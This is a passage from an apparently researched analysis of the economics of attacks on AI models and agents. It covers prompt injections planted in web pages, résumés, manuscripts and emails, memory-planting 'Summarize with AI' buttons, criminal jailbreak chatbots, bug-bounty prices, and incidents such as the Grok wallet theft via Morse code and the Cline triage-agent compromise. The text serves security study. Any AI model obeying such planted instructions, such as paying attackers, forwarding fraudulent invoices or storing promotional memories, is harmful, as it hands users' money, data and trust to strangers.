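Neither group earns anything from a success, so V is zero in the formula for the attacker's profit. They plant the text because it costs them almost nothing. Their numbers probably depend on how much AI companies crawl and how much site owners resent the crawling. The total number of injections could therefore rise because of a dispute over copying, even if what agents can pay for or steal has not changed.

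Security companies often describe such pages in more alarming terms. Palo Alto Networks grades severity by what would happen if the instruction worked, so one hidden line telling an AI to delete its database is "critical", however unlikely any AI is to obey it. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One tells the AI to claim that copyright prevents it from answering and to write a poem about corn instead. Another tells it to keep repeating the word "cows" and to credit the site's author. A third is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani classes one case as an attempt to steal a secret key, but the text also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden answer in hacking competitions, so the page may have been a puzzle.

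One of the ten contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through a PayPal link. Sewani argues that the exact sum and detailed steps show an attack that was ready to use. A joke is at least as plausible, because PayPal knows who owns the account and may be able to reverse the payment, and a request for $5,000 is more likely to hit a spending limit than a request for $5. Palo Alto Networks listed the same site, so the two reports may describe the work of one author.

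Forcepoint suspected organised tooling because several sites used the same wording. In the academic collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. But people copying a popular joke could produce the same repetition, and Khodayari and colleagues found no sign of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

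Many injections stay up for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. The sample leaves out injections that had disappeared before October 2025, so 66% is not the share of all injections that last a year. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in the pages' HTML elements were gone, or at least no longer shown to the researchers' browser.

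### What models do with the text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted texts worked. They took 100 different injections and the pages that contained them, converted each page into four formats, and asked 13 models to summarise the results. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open-weight models did so in 4.2% of runs, and closed commercial models in 0.6%. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

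Injections succeeded 3.9% of the time when the researchers reduced a page to plain text, and 1.1% when they left in the HTML, which can reveal that a passage is invisible to people. Developers who strip out the HTML to save tokens may make injections more effective. But part of the difference came from failed runs. With the HTML included, some pages were too long for some models, and a fifth of the runs ended in an error.

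The models had no tools, and most of the texts asked for something harmless, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a live agent would hand over money. Attackers trying to steal money would also word their instructions more carefully than pranksters do.

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) reports a small field test that is the closest thing to a measurement on the live web. For 11 days in April 2026, a researcher hid a harmless instruction on his own website, telling any agent that read it to fetch an address and report its own name. The address received 48 outside requests. Eleven contained the code that identified the hidden text, and none completed both parts of the instruction. Crawlers from OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu sent most of the partial responses. These may not have been hijacks, because crawlers routinely fetch any address they find, whether or not a language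 model has processed the page.

The experiment ended when a stranger reported the hidden text to the website's hosting company as a breach of its rules. An attacker might lose a page the same way.

### Promotion by lawful companies

In February 2026, Microsoft described a commercial use of planted text. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and law.

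The links typically sit behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Many assistants now keep notes about their users' preferences. If the assistant saves this instruction, a single click could influence its advice months later, when the user has forgotten the company's website.

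This technique is a borderline case of prompt injection, because the assistant receives the text as if the user had typed it. However, the company wrote the text, and the user has probably not read it. Teaching the assistant to obey its user and distrust web pages would not help, because the text appears to come from the user.

Microsoft did not report how many assistants had stored the instruction. It found that the effect varied between products and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several of the reported cases in its own assistant, Copilot. The result is therefore another count of attempts, though the wording makes their purpose unusually clear.

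All 31 were real companies, with no hackers or scammers among them, and one sold security products. Lawful firms have several advantages over thieves in this business:

- They already have visitors, so they don't need to pay to attract agents.
- They can use any assistant that has a memory or gives recommendations. It does not need a payment account or access to private files.
- They collect their gains as ordinary sales, so they need no mules.
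- They can use free software to add the buttons. Microsoft traced the trend to such tools, whose makers advertise them as a "growth hack".
- Like the shopkeeper with his hidden text, they face few refunds and little risk of punishment, so they can leave the text in place for years.

As an illustration, suppose a firm pays a web designer $50 to install the buttons, and 10,000 readers click on them in a year. If 1% of the readers' assistants store the instruction, the firm has influenced 100 assistants. If two of their users then each buy something that earns the firm $100, it has made $200 from an outlay of $50. A thief who influenced the same 100 assistants would gain nothing unless some of them could pay him or send him something valuable.

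The firm also loses little when the trick fails, because the button still produces a useful summary. Its rivals then have a reason to copy the trick, as in the sellers' dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues described. The main risk is to the firm's reputation, and it has been small so far. Microsoft replaced the companies' names with descriptions such as "financial blog" in the examples it published.

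### Job applicants and academics

Individuals have a similar incentive when software helps decide whether to interview them or publish their work. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They used a program to find text that a computer could extract but a person could not see, such as white letters on a white background. They then used a language model to classify the text as an accident or an attempt at manipulation.

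The program flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Manual checks suggested that roughly 86% of these detections were correct. The researchers also checked 100 résumés that their detectors had passed, found nothing hidden, and concluded that they had missed few cases. But the sample is too small to establish that, because up to about 3% of the passed résumés could still have been manipulated. At that upper limit, the true share of manipulated résumés would be several times higher.

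In more than 90% of the hidden passages, applicants had listed skills or invented experience to match the job advertisement, without including any instructions. This trick is older than language models and also works on software that only counts keywords. The researchers classified only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, as containing instructions to the model.

This history makes the résumés a useful test of whether attacks grow with the use of AI. In the data set that goes back furthest, the rate of hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect, without direct evidence, that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that applicants later became afraid of being caught. Recruiters were presumably still adopting language models in 2025, so adoption alone was not enough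 to keep the rate rising. But the estimated number of manipulated résumés in hireEZ's newer data set kept growing, because the company received more applications.

Applicants may also gain less from hidden self-promotion as more of them use it. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites experiments in which it improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the benefit collapsed once many did.

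Some academics have put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. In July 2025, after a report in the newspaper Nikkei Asia, a search of a large public archive of research papers found 18 such manuscripts, according to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025). The shortest instructions only demanded a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation.

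One defence of the practice is that the hidden text was a trap for reviewers who improperly leave their work to AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. To set a trap, they could have asked for an unusual word, as the website owners do. The 18 papers may be a small part of the total, because authors can remove the hidden text between review and publication.

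The hidden instructions may not have helped. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction to give only praise and no criticism. The model listed weaknesses anyway, and its review was positive with or without the hidden text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises other experiments, which found that hidden instructions could raise ratings and reduce the number of reported weaknesses. The survey also reports that rewriting papers, without adding hidden text or changing their scientific content, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

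Like the applicants' keywords, such rewriting is meant to influence a model without giving it instructions, so searches for suspicious commands will miss it. Two general-purpose injection detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested on résumés caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones. A third detector caught 87%, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged had not been manipulated.

### Fraud against AI gatekeepers

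Fraudsters can plant text to get past software that protects people from fraud. In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts, hidden in different ways, to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it. The company believed this was the first reported case of its kind.

The money would come from human shoppers, so the scheme does not require an agent that can pay. Each approval gives the fraudster another chance to run a scam he already knows how to run. Planting several copies of the instruction takes little more effort than planting one, and only one needs to get through. Palo Alto Networks was "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" of such an attack working against a deployed reviewer.

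Email filters are a similar target. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice sent in September 2025, with hidden text that told any language model to classify the message as benign. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen in the wild were attempts to fool security tools.

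Some phishers pad their emails with invisible, harmless prose about something like sportswear instead of instructions to the filter, hoping that a model will judge the whole email by that prose. A researcher told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work." Filters also have other evidence. Sublime Security caught one such email because it imitated a brand, used urgent language, contained suspicious links and came from a first-time sender.

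Counts of hidden text in email can also be misleading because invisible characters have uses other than prompt injection. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a detector for a set of invisible characters that attackers can use to write secret instructions. An early version also flagged the emojis for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft corrected this, detections rose sharply on 9 February 2026 because of a wave of ordinary phishing on financial themes, whose senders were using the characters to evade filters.

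### Fraud against agents that pay or forward

Few of the planted texts try to take money through the agent. Two campaigns that the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026 come closer than most. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software. Its owner filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a coding problem might find it. Hidden text told the agent that it needed a $3 licence to fix an error, which it could pay for by card or in the cryptocurrency ether. A buyer would receive a fake licence key. The page made the same offer to human programmers.

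The fraudster's digital wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media none matched the small amount requested on the website. They may have come from earlier scams. Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested that sums of $1 to $5 could be deliberate, since they attract little suspicion and fall within most agents' spending limits.

An attacker who collects such small sums needs far more successes. The attacker in the earlier example broke even at a success rate of 0.15%. At $3 per hijack, with nothing recovered, he would need 50 payments from the 1,000 suitable agents to cover his $150, which is a success rate of 5%. He may still manage that if agents treat a $3 licence as a routine purchase, or if he can attract many more of them. Zscaler linked the website to nine others with similar hidden text, on subjects from restaurant bookings to visas. One of them, which sold running shoes, had already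 appeared in Palo Alto Networks' report in March. The same person may therefore be behind several of the payment scams on record.

Zscaler also built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test took place in a sandbox with no real money, though Zscaler's report described the results as "measurable real-world impact". Zscaler did not say how often each model paid.

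In the second campaign, a fake website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first. When Zscaler provided the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. An agent that knows the correct address in advance is therefore much harder to deceive than one that has to judge an unfamiliar page by its contents.

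Later accounts described these attempts as successful thefts. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, stated that the campaigns had resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler had reported no losses to agents' owners. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would record two successful attacks, whereas the original source describes two attempts and a laboratory test.

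The clearest attempt to use an agent in a large fraud came on 22 October 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign, which Sublime Security detected. The emails contained invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the target company, added fabricated earlier correspondence and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts.

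The emails also contained an instruction, in invisible characters, for an AI agent to forward the message and attached invoice to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. The fraudster did not ask the agent to pay anyone or reveal a secret. He apparently hoped the invoice would enter the normal payment process, where a colleague or another program might trust it because it came from the controller.

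Restricting the agent to approved recipients can prevent data theft, but it would not stop the agent from forwarding the invoice within the company if colleagues are on the list. The agent also doesn't need a payment account, because the people and systems that receive the invoice already have one.

Sublime Security tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. Trent's account gives no success rate and mentions no company that paid. The fraudster could still profit even if agents almost never obeyed. If the hidden text led to one extra payment for every 10,000 emails, it would be worth $8.80 per email, and he was sending the emails anyway. In July, Proofpoint had not yet seen this combination of ordinary fraud and hidden text in regular use.

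Sublime Security profits from concern about such attacks. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists a product announcement about stopping prompt injection in email on 21 October, the day before the campaign, and the report on the campaign five days later. A company is more likely to notice an attack once it has built a detector for it, so the timing is no reason to doubt that the emails existed. But the date of the first sighting may reflect when somebody began to look rather than when such attacks began. Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler also sell protection against the attacks they report. Google and Microsoft sell AI assistants as well as security, so they have reasons both to publicise the threat and to reassure their customers.

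## Prices: what people pay for jailbreaks and injection tools

Criminals buy and sell tools for attacking AI systems, and AI companies pay a *bug bounty* to the first person who reports a weakness. These prices give some idea of what an attack is worth. A completed sale is better evidence of demand than an asking price, which a seller can set without finding a buyer. A bounty shows how much a company will pay to learn of a weakness before criminals use it.

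Even a completed sale does not show that an attack makes money, because the buyer pays for the tool, as part of his cost C, before he knows how many agents he can hijack with it.

### Injection tools from $150 a month

In July 2026 Proofpoint described four kinds of prompt injection tool on sale in closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Each generates content that looks ordinary to a person but contains instructions for an AI agent.

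| Tool generates | Where the instructions go | Possible advantage for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | White text on a white background | Mail assistants may read them automatically |
| PDF files | Inside an ordinary document, such as a confidentiality agreement | Virus scanners find nothing wrong with the file |
| Calendar invitations | In what looks like the meeting's agenda | The invitation can enter a calendar before its owner accepts it |
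| Web pages | In the page's code or in an advertisement, for example in an image's description | Advertisements could reach agents on other people's websites |

Proofpoint calls these techniques experimental. It thought it was debatable whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs, because of where the tool had put it. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) also notes that nobody knows how consistently agents will obey such text. Proofpoint gave no sales figures, so $150 is only an asking price.

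If each hijack earns $100, as in the earlier worked example, two hijacks a month would cover the fee. A customer who never hijacks anything will presumably cancel, so renewals would be better evidence that the tool works than first sales.

The decision to sell a tool instead of using it is weak evidence either way about whether the tool works. Even a tool that works can be worth selling, because 50 subscribers at $150 a month would bring in $7,500 a month, and the subscribers would have to find the victims, move the stolen money and risk arrest.

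Buyers also have cheap alternatives. The code for PIMiner is public, and its search for working injections cost about $147 at ordinary prices. Anyone can also hide an injection as white text on a white background. A subscriber pays mainly for convenience, unless the seller's injections work better than those a public program can find.

### Criminal chatbots in 2023

There is better evidence of actual sales for an older product, chatbots that help with crime. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 25 advertisements for 14 such services. Some sellers jailbroke a commercial model, while others ran an "uncensored" model that did not refuse harmful requests. Most services charged a subscription, and prices ranged from $5 to $199 a month.

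More expensive tools were not always better. BadGPT cost $120 a month but ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with its normal restrictions. DarkGPT cost 78 cents for 50 messages and was among the best at writing malicious code.

Sellers also cheated their customers. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access to any of them. Criminals who are cheated this way have little legal recourse, and the risk lowers what they will pay even an honest seller. If one seller in three delivers nothing and buyers cannot tell which, they will value a $150 tool at no more than $100.

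WormGPT nevertheless found customers. Lin and colleagues traced two of its cryptocurrency addresses, which received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The amounts matched WormGPT's prices, so these were probably real sales. The payments came from at most 84 customers, some of whom may have received nothing. They are evidence that people would pay for what WormGPT advertised, but not that it helped anyone commit a crime.

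Lin and colleagues also found 198 chatbots with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, public websites for sharing chatbots. The advertised functions of all 212 products give some idea of what buyers wanted: 93% could write malicious code, 42% could write phishing emails and 17% could make scam websites. On FlowGPT, each malicious chatbot had about 10,600 uses on average, compared with 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. Some of these users were probably just curious, but chatbots that anyone could find must have limited what the underground sellers could charge.

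Conventional malware was not clearly more expensive than the chatbots. Lin and colleagues compared them with a computer worm on sale for $399, twice the monthly price of the most expensive chatbot. If that was a one-time price, a subscriber to that chatbot would have spent as much after two months.

By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked. Three had stopped working because OpenAI retired the old models they depended on. But 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so counting advertisements would have made the market look much healthier than it was.

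### Stolen accounts

In a lawsuit it expanded in February 2025, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using commercial AI models at strangers' expense. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' login details that had leaked onto public websites and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. It then altered what the services would produce and resold access, with instructions for making forbidden content.

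Microsoft said the group's customers had made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities, among other sexually explicit material. These customers can see at once whether the product works, so they are harder to cheat than people buying malicious code they cannot read.

The group sold a jailbreak and a stolen account together, so its prices would not show what the jailbreak alone was worth. Those prices could also be far below the victim's loss. If a customer pays $20 and uses $500 of computing, the account's owner gets the $500 bill, and the seller can still profit because he doesn't pay for the computing.

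### Why open-weight models limit the price

A buyer will not pay for a jailbreak if another model will do the same work for less. The alternative is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The most he should pay for a jailbreak is:

(value of the jailbroken model's work − its running cost) − (value of the open-weight model's work − its running cost)

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured these running costs in July 2026, using simulated attacks on computer networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Suppose a criminal values the result at $1,000 if a jailbroken Opus does the work and at $900 if GLM does it. After running costs, Opus's work is worth $915 to him and GLM's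 is worth $854, so the jailbreak is worth at most $61. If the jailbreak tax reduces the value of Opus's work to $900 as well, GLM is the better choice even if the jailbreak is free, because Opus costs more to run.

On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the long simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI put the overall gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was weaker on the long attacks but much cheaper, at $1.19 a run.

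These models also do little to stop a criminal. AISI got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by trying again, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also helped without refusing to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. But it was far behind the leading American models at this work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

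In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but did not work on Claude models with safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. Still, the result illustrates why people might pay for a jailbreak for a closed model when one for an open-weight model costs almost nothing.

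The research group Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack six releases of the web browser Firefox (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users, and the model turned these fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Someone who wants such an exploit has little reason to spend more than that on a jailbreak and a closed model combined. However, the published fixes gave GLM-5.3 a clue to each flaw, so a closed model's advantage might be worth more to someone looking for flaws that nobody has found.

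A closed model also exposes the buyer to detection, because its developer can monitor him and close his account. Nobody can do this if he runs an open-weight model privately, so he will pay less to jailbreak a closed one. The largest open-weight models are less private in practice, because few people own computers that can run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in what Moonshot calls the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A criminal would probably have to rent hardware to run it or use a hosting company, and either provider could keep records.

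### What would make jailbreaks more valuable

Demand for jailbreaks would rise if closed models pulled further ahead of open-weight ones. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months before. Suppose a jailbroken new model would earn a criminal $500 a month more than any open-weight model could. With a six-month gap, the jailbreak would be worth at most $3,000 before open-weight models caught up. With a 12-month gap, it could be worth $6,000 if the developer did not block it sooner.

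A gap measured in months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, AISI observed unusually large jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. If closed models improve quickly, a six-month lag could cost a criminal far more than $500 a month.

Stricter open-weight models could also raise demand, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training so that it would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

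| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (earlier model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |

Removing training material may work better than teaching a model to refuse, because people who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily but would have to teach the model any knowledge it lacks. Even so, the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

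A criminal can also choose DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot's restraint leaves him only 4.8 percentage points worse off (85.7% instead of 90.5%). Jailbreaks would become much more valuable only if all the leading open-weight developers made similar cuts. Even then, nobody can recall the models that people have already downloaded. Stricter releases can therefore only slow the improvement of a criminal's alternatives, and demand for jailbreaks would grow mainly as closed models improved.

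Open-weight models don't limit the price of a prompt injection, because they can write malware but can't give a criminal access to a stranger's mailbox or payment account. Criminals can reach those accounts without hijacking an agent, for example by phishing, which Proofpoint thinks still works too well for most of them to switch. A working injection therefore becomes more valuable as people give agents more permissions, whereas a jailbreak can lose its value whenever somebody releases a better open-weight model.

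### What defenders pay

Anthropic and OpenAI offer bounties for certain jailbreaks, and OpenAI also offers them for hijacks of agents. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and two OpenAI announcements, one of a higher reward for biology jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026) and one of a new programme for safety problems in its products (OpenAI, 2026).

| Programme | What it rewards | Maximum | What it excludes |
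|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Model Safety | A new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Narrow jailbreaks, other subjects, ordinary software flaws |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Other subjects |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | A prompt injection that makes a user's agent leak data or do harm | $7,500 | Jailbreaks, and injections that work less than half the time |

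Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the $7,500 figure, which dates from the programme's launch in March. All three sums are maximums. Anthropic scales its payments to how detailed and accurate the forbidden answers are, and OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success on its biology challenge.

These programmes hardly compete with the criminal market that Lin and colleagues studied, because its customers mostly wanted malicious code and phishing emails. Someone who finds a jailbreak for those purposes can email it to Anthropic but is not promised payment. For biology, though, one successful report to Anthropic could earn more than WormGPT's two addresses received in nearly two months.

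Conventional software flaws can bring much larger rewards. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top payment for an exceptional, critical flaw to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The maximum is $100,000 without bonuses, and $30,000 for more ordinary critical flaws (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*). One such flaw could expose millions of customers at once, and engineers can usually fix it permanently, whereas a slightly different prompt injection may work the day after a company pays for the first.

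Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers. In rules published in May 2026, Anthropic also said it was preparing a general fix for flaws that let Claude Code run commands without the user's permission. In the meantime, it still welcomed reports of such flaws but would probably treat them as duplicates, and it pays only for the first report of a flaw. A researcher could therefore find a way to run code on someone's computer and earn nothing, although a criminal might find it very valuable.

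### Do higher bounties mean harder attacks?

Rewards for jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later offer of $25,000, in a programme that tested safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic now offers $35,000. OpenAI raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026.

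One explanation is that jailbreaks have become harder to find. A researcher has a financial reason to look for one if:

reward × chance of winning it > hours of work × value of an hour

A researcher who values her time at $100 an hour and has a 10% chance of winning $50,000 breaks even at 50 hours of work. If her chance falls to 5%, the reward would have to double to justify the same hours. At $100 an hour, though, the seven-hour search for a universal jailbreak that AISI reported in 2025 would have cost only about $700. The rest of a $50,000 reward must reflect the risk of failure, the greater difficulty of jailbreaking newer models, the rarity of the skill, or the company's fear of what a jailbreak could do.

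OpenAI's July announcement suggests that difficulty was not the only reason. The company doubled the reward for both the new GPT-5.6 and the older GPT-5.5, which already had a $25,000 bounty. GPT-5.5 would not have suddenly become twice as hard to break. OpenAI may have learned that the old reward attracted too few capable people, or become more worried about biological misuse.

Schechter's *cost to break* is a better way to interpret these rewards. If many skilled people know about a $50,000 offer and nobody claims it, finding a jailbreak probably costs them more than that. If several people claim it in the first week, the cost is probably much lower. But Anthropic and OpenAI admit only selected applicants to their biology programmes and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders know the size of the reward but not how many people have tried for it or won it.

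Some bounties reflect urgency more than difficulty. Schock reported that OpenAI will run temporary campaigns with higher rewards for flaws in new features. Such flaws are probably easier to find than those in features that researchers have examined for years, but the company wants to find them before criminals do. Organisers may also raise rewards to attract more people. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

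A company can also look for flaws itself instead of paying outsiders. On 2 November OpenAI announced that its staff and the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's systems. It improved its bug bounties at the same time, so it apparently expects outsiders to find flaws that this exercise would miss. As AI makes searching cheaper, defenders may pay more in total for flaws even if each one takes less work to find.

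The $7,500 maximum for hijacking an agent looks low compared with what a thief could earn from the attack. OpenAI requires an injection to work at least half the time, which makes reports easy to verify. An injection that succeeds once in 100 attempts would earn a researcher nothing, although the attacker in the worked example breaks even at a success rate of 0.15%. If an injection that worked half the time reached the 1,000 suitable agents in that example, it would hijack 500 of them and bring in $50,000 after recovery.

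That figure is a high estimate, since few of the agents may be having the right kind of conversation and banks would probably notice so many payments to one person. The thief also risks prison, whereas a researcher can collect her reward openly. But he needs only 75 hijacks at $100 each to match OpenAI's maximum reward, or eight if people trusted their agents with enough money for each hijack to yield $1,000.

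## Recorded incidents: what was taken, and why the counts are low

Few recorded incidents involve a confirmed loss through a hijacked agent. Two cases from 2026 are documented well enough to separate the attacker's gains from the victims' losses. In both, manipulating a model was only one step in the attack, and the damage depended on what the systems behind the model had permission to do.

### The Grok wallet

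On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to write a payment order that another AI system, Bankrbot, carried out. Grok answers people in public posts. Bankrbot is an agent that trades and transfers cryptocurrency for people who write to it in plain English, including on X. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account had acquired a wallet this way, though nobody at xAI administered it.

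CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft in four steps:

1. The attacker identified a digital membership pass for Bankr's club in Grok's wallet. The pass had expanded the wallet's power to make transfers.
2. He posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded the message and published the result, a plain request for Bankrbot to send 3 billion units of a token called DRB.
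4. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the attacker.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker had given the wallet this pass. The original message is no longer on X, so the account of the second and third steps relies on other people's descriptions of it.

Translating Morse code is harmless, and Bankrbot was built to follow orders from the account that controlled the wallet. Each system did roughly what its makers intended, but together they let a stranger spend money that wasn't his. The case is an imperfect example of indirect prompt injection, because Grok received the message directly from the attacker. Bankrbot is a clearer example of a confused deputy, because it could check which account had posted the order but not who had originated it.

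An attacker normally depends on q, the share of agents that already have the tool he needs, but this attacker could give his target the missing permission as a gift.

Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto puts it near $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, later said 80% of the funds had come back. At the $174,000 valuation, the remaining 20% is worth about $35,000.

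Some reports described the 20% the attacker kept as an informal bug bounty. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the whole incident theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group said he had offered to return the other 80% only after its members obtained his personal details. If so, the recovery rate r depended on identifying him. Banks cannot reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, and an anonymous thief could have kept five times as much. Herley assumes that online attackers run a negligible risk of arrest. That may be truer of someone who hides text on a web page than of someone who steals in public view.

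The theft also affected token holders who had no connection with the wallet. According to ThreatCluster, the token's price temporarily fell by 40%, which reduced the value of their holdings without enriching the attacker. He may have received less than $174,000, since selling so many tokens at once would have pushed the price down.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent was protected against this attack because it ignored all replies from Grok. The rule was meant to stop one model from passing injected orders to another, but the developers left it out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stricter block. A limit on the size of payments would also have worked, without any change to either model. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the attacker would have taken less than 1% as much before anyone could notice.

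### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its maintainers set up a separate agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports filed on the project's GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run shell commands while analysing it.

The sorting agent had no permission to change Cline's code or publish new versions. But it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later runs, with the program that built Cline's nightly releases. That program had access to the credentials for publishing Cline. An outsider who got Claude to run his code could therefore leave altered files in the cache, wait for the release program to use them, and then steal the credentials.

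The security researcher Adnan Khan found this weakness and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). His account and Cline's give the following order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline introduces the sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and receives no answer |
| 31 January to 3 February | The release program fails in ways that suggest someone has tampered with the cache |
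| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but cancels the wrong credential for npm, a public registry of software packages |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to have working credentials |
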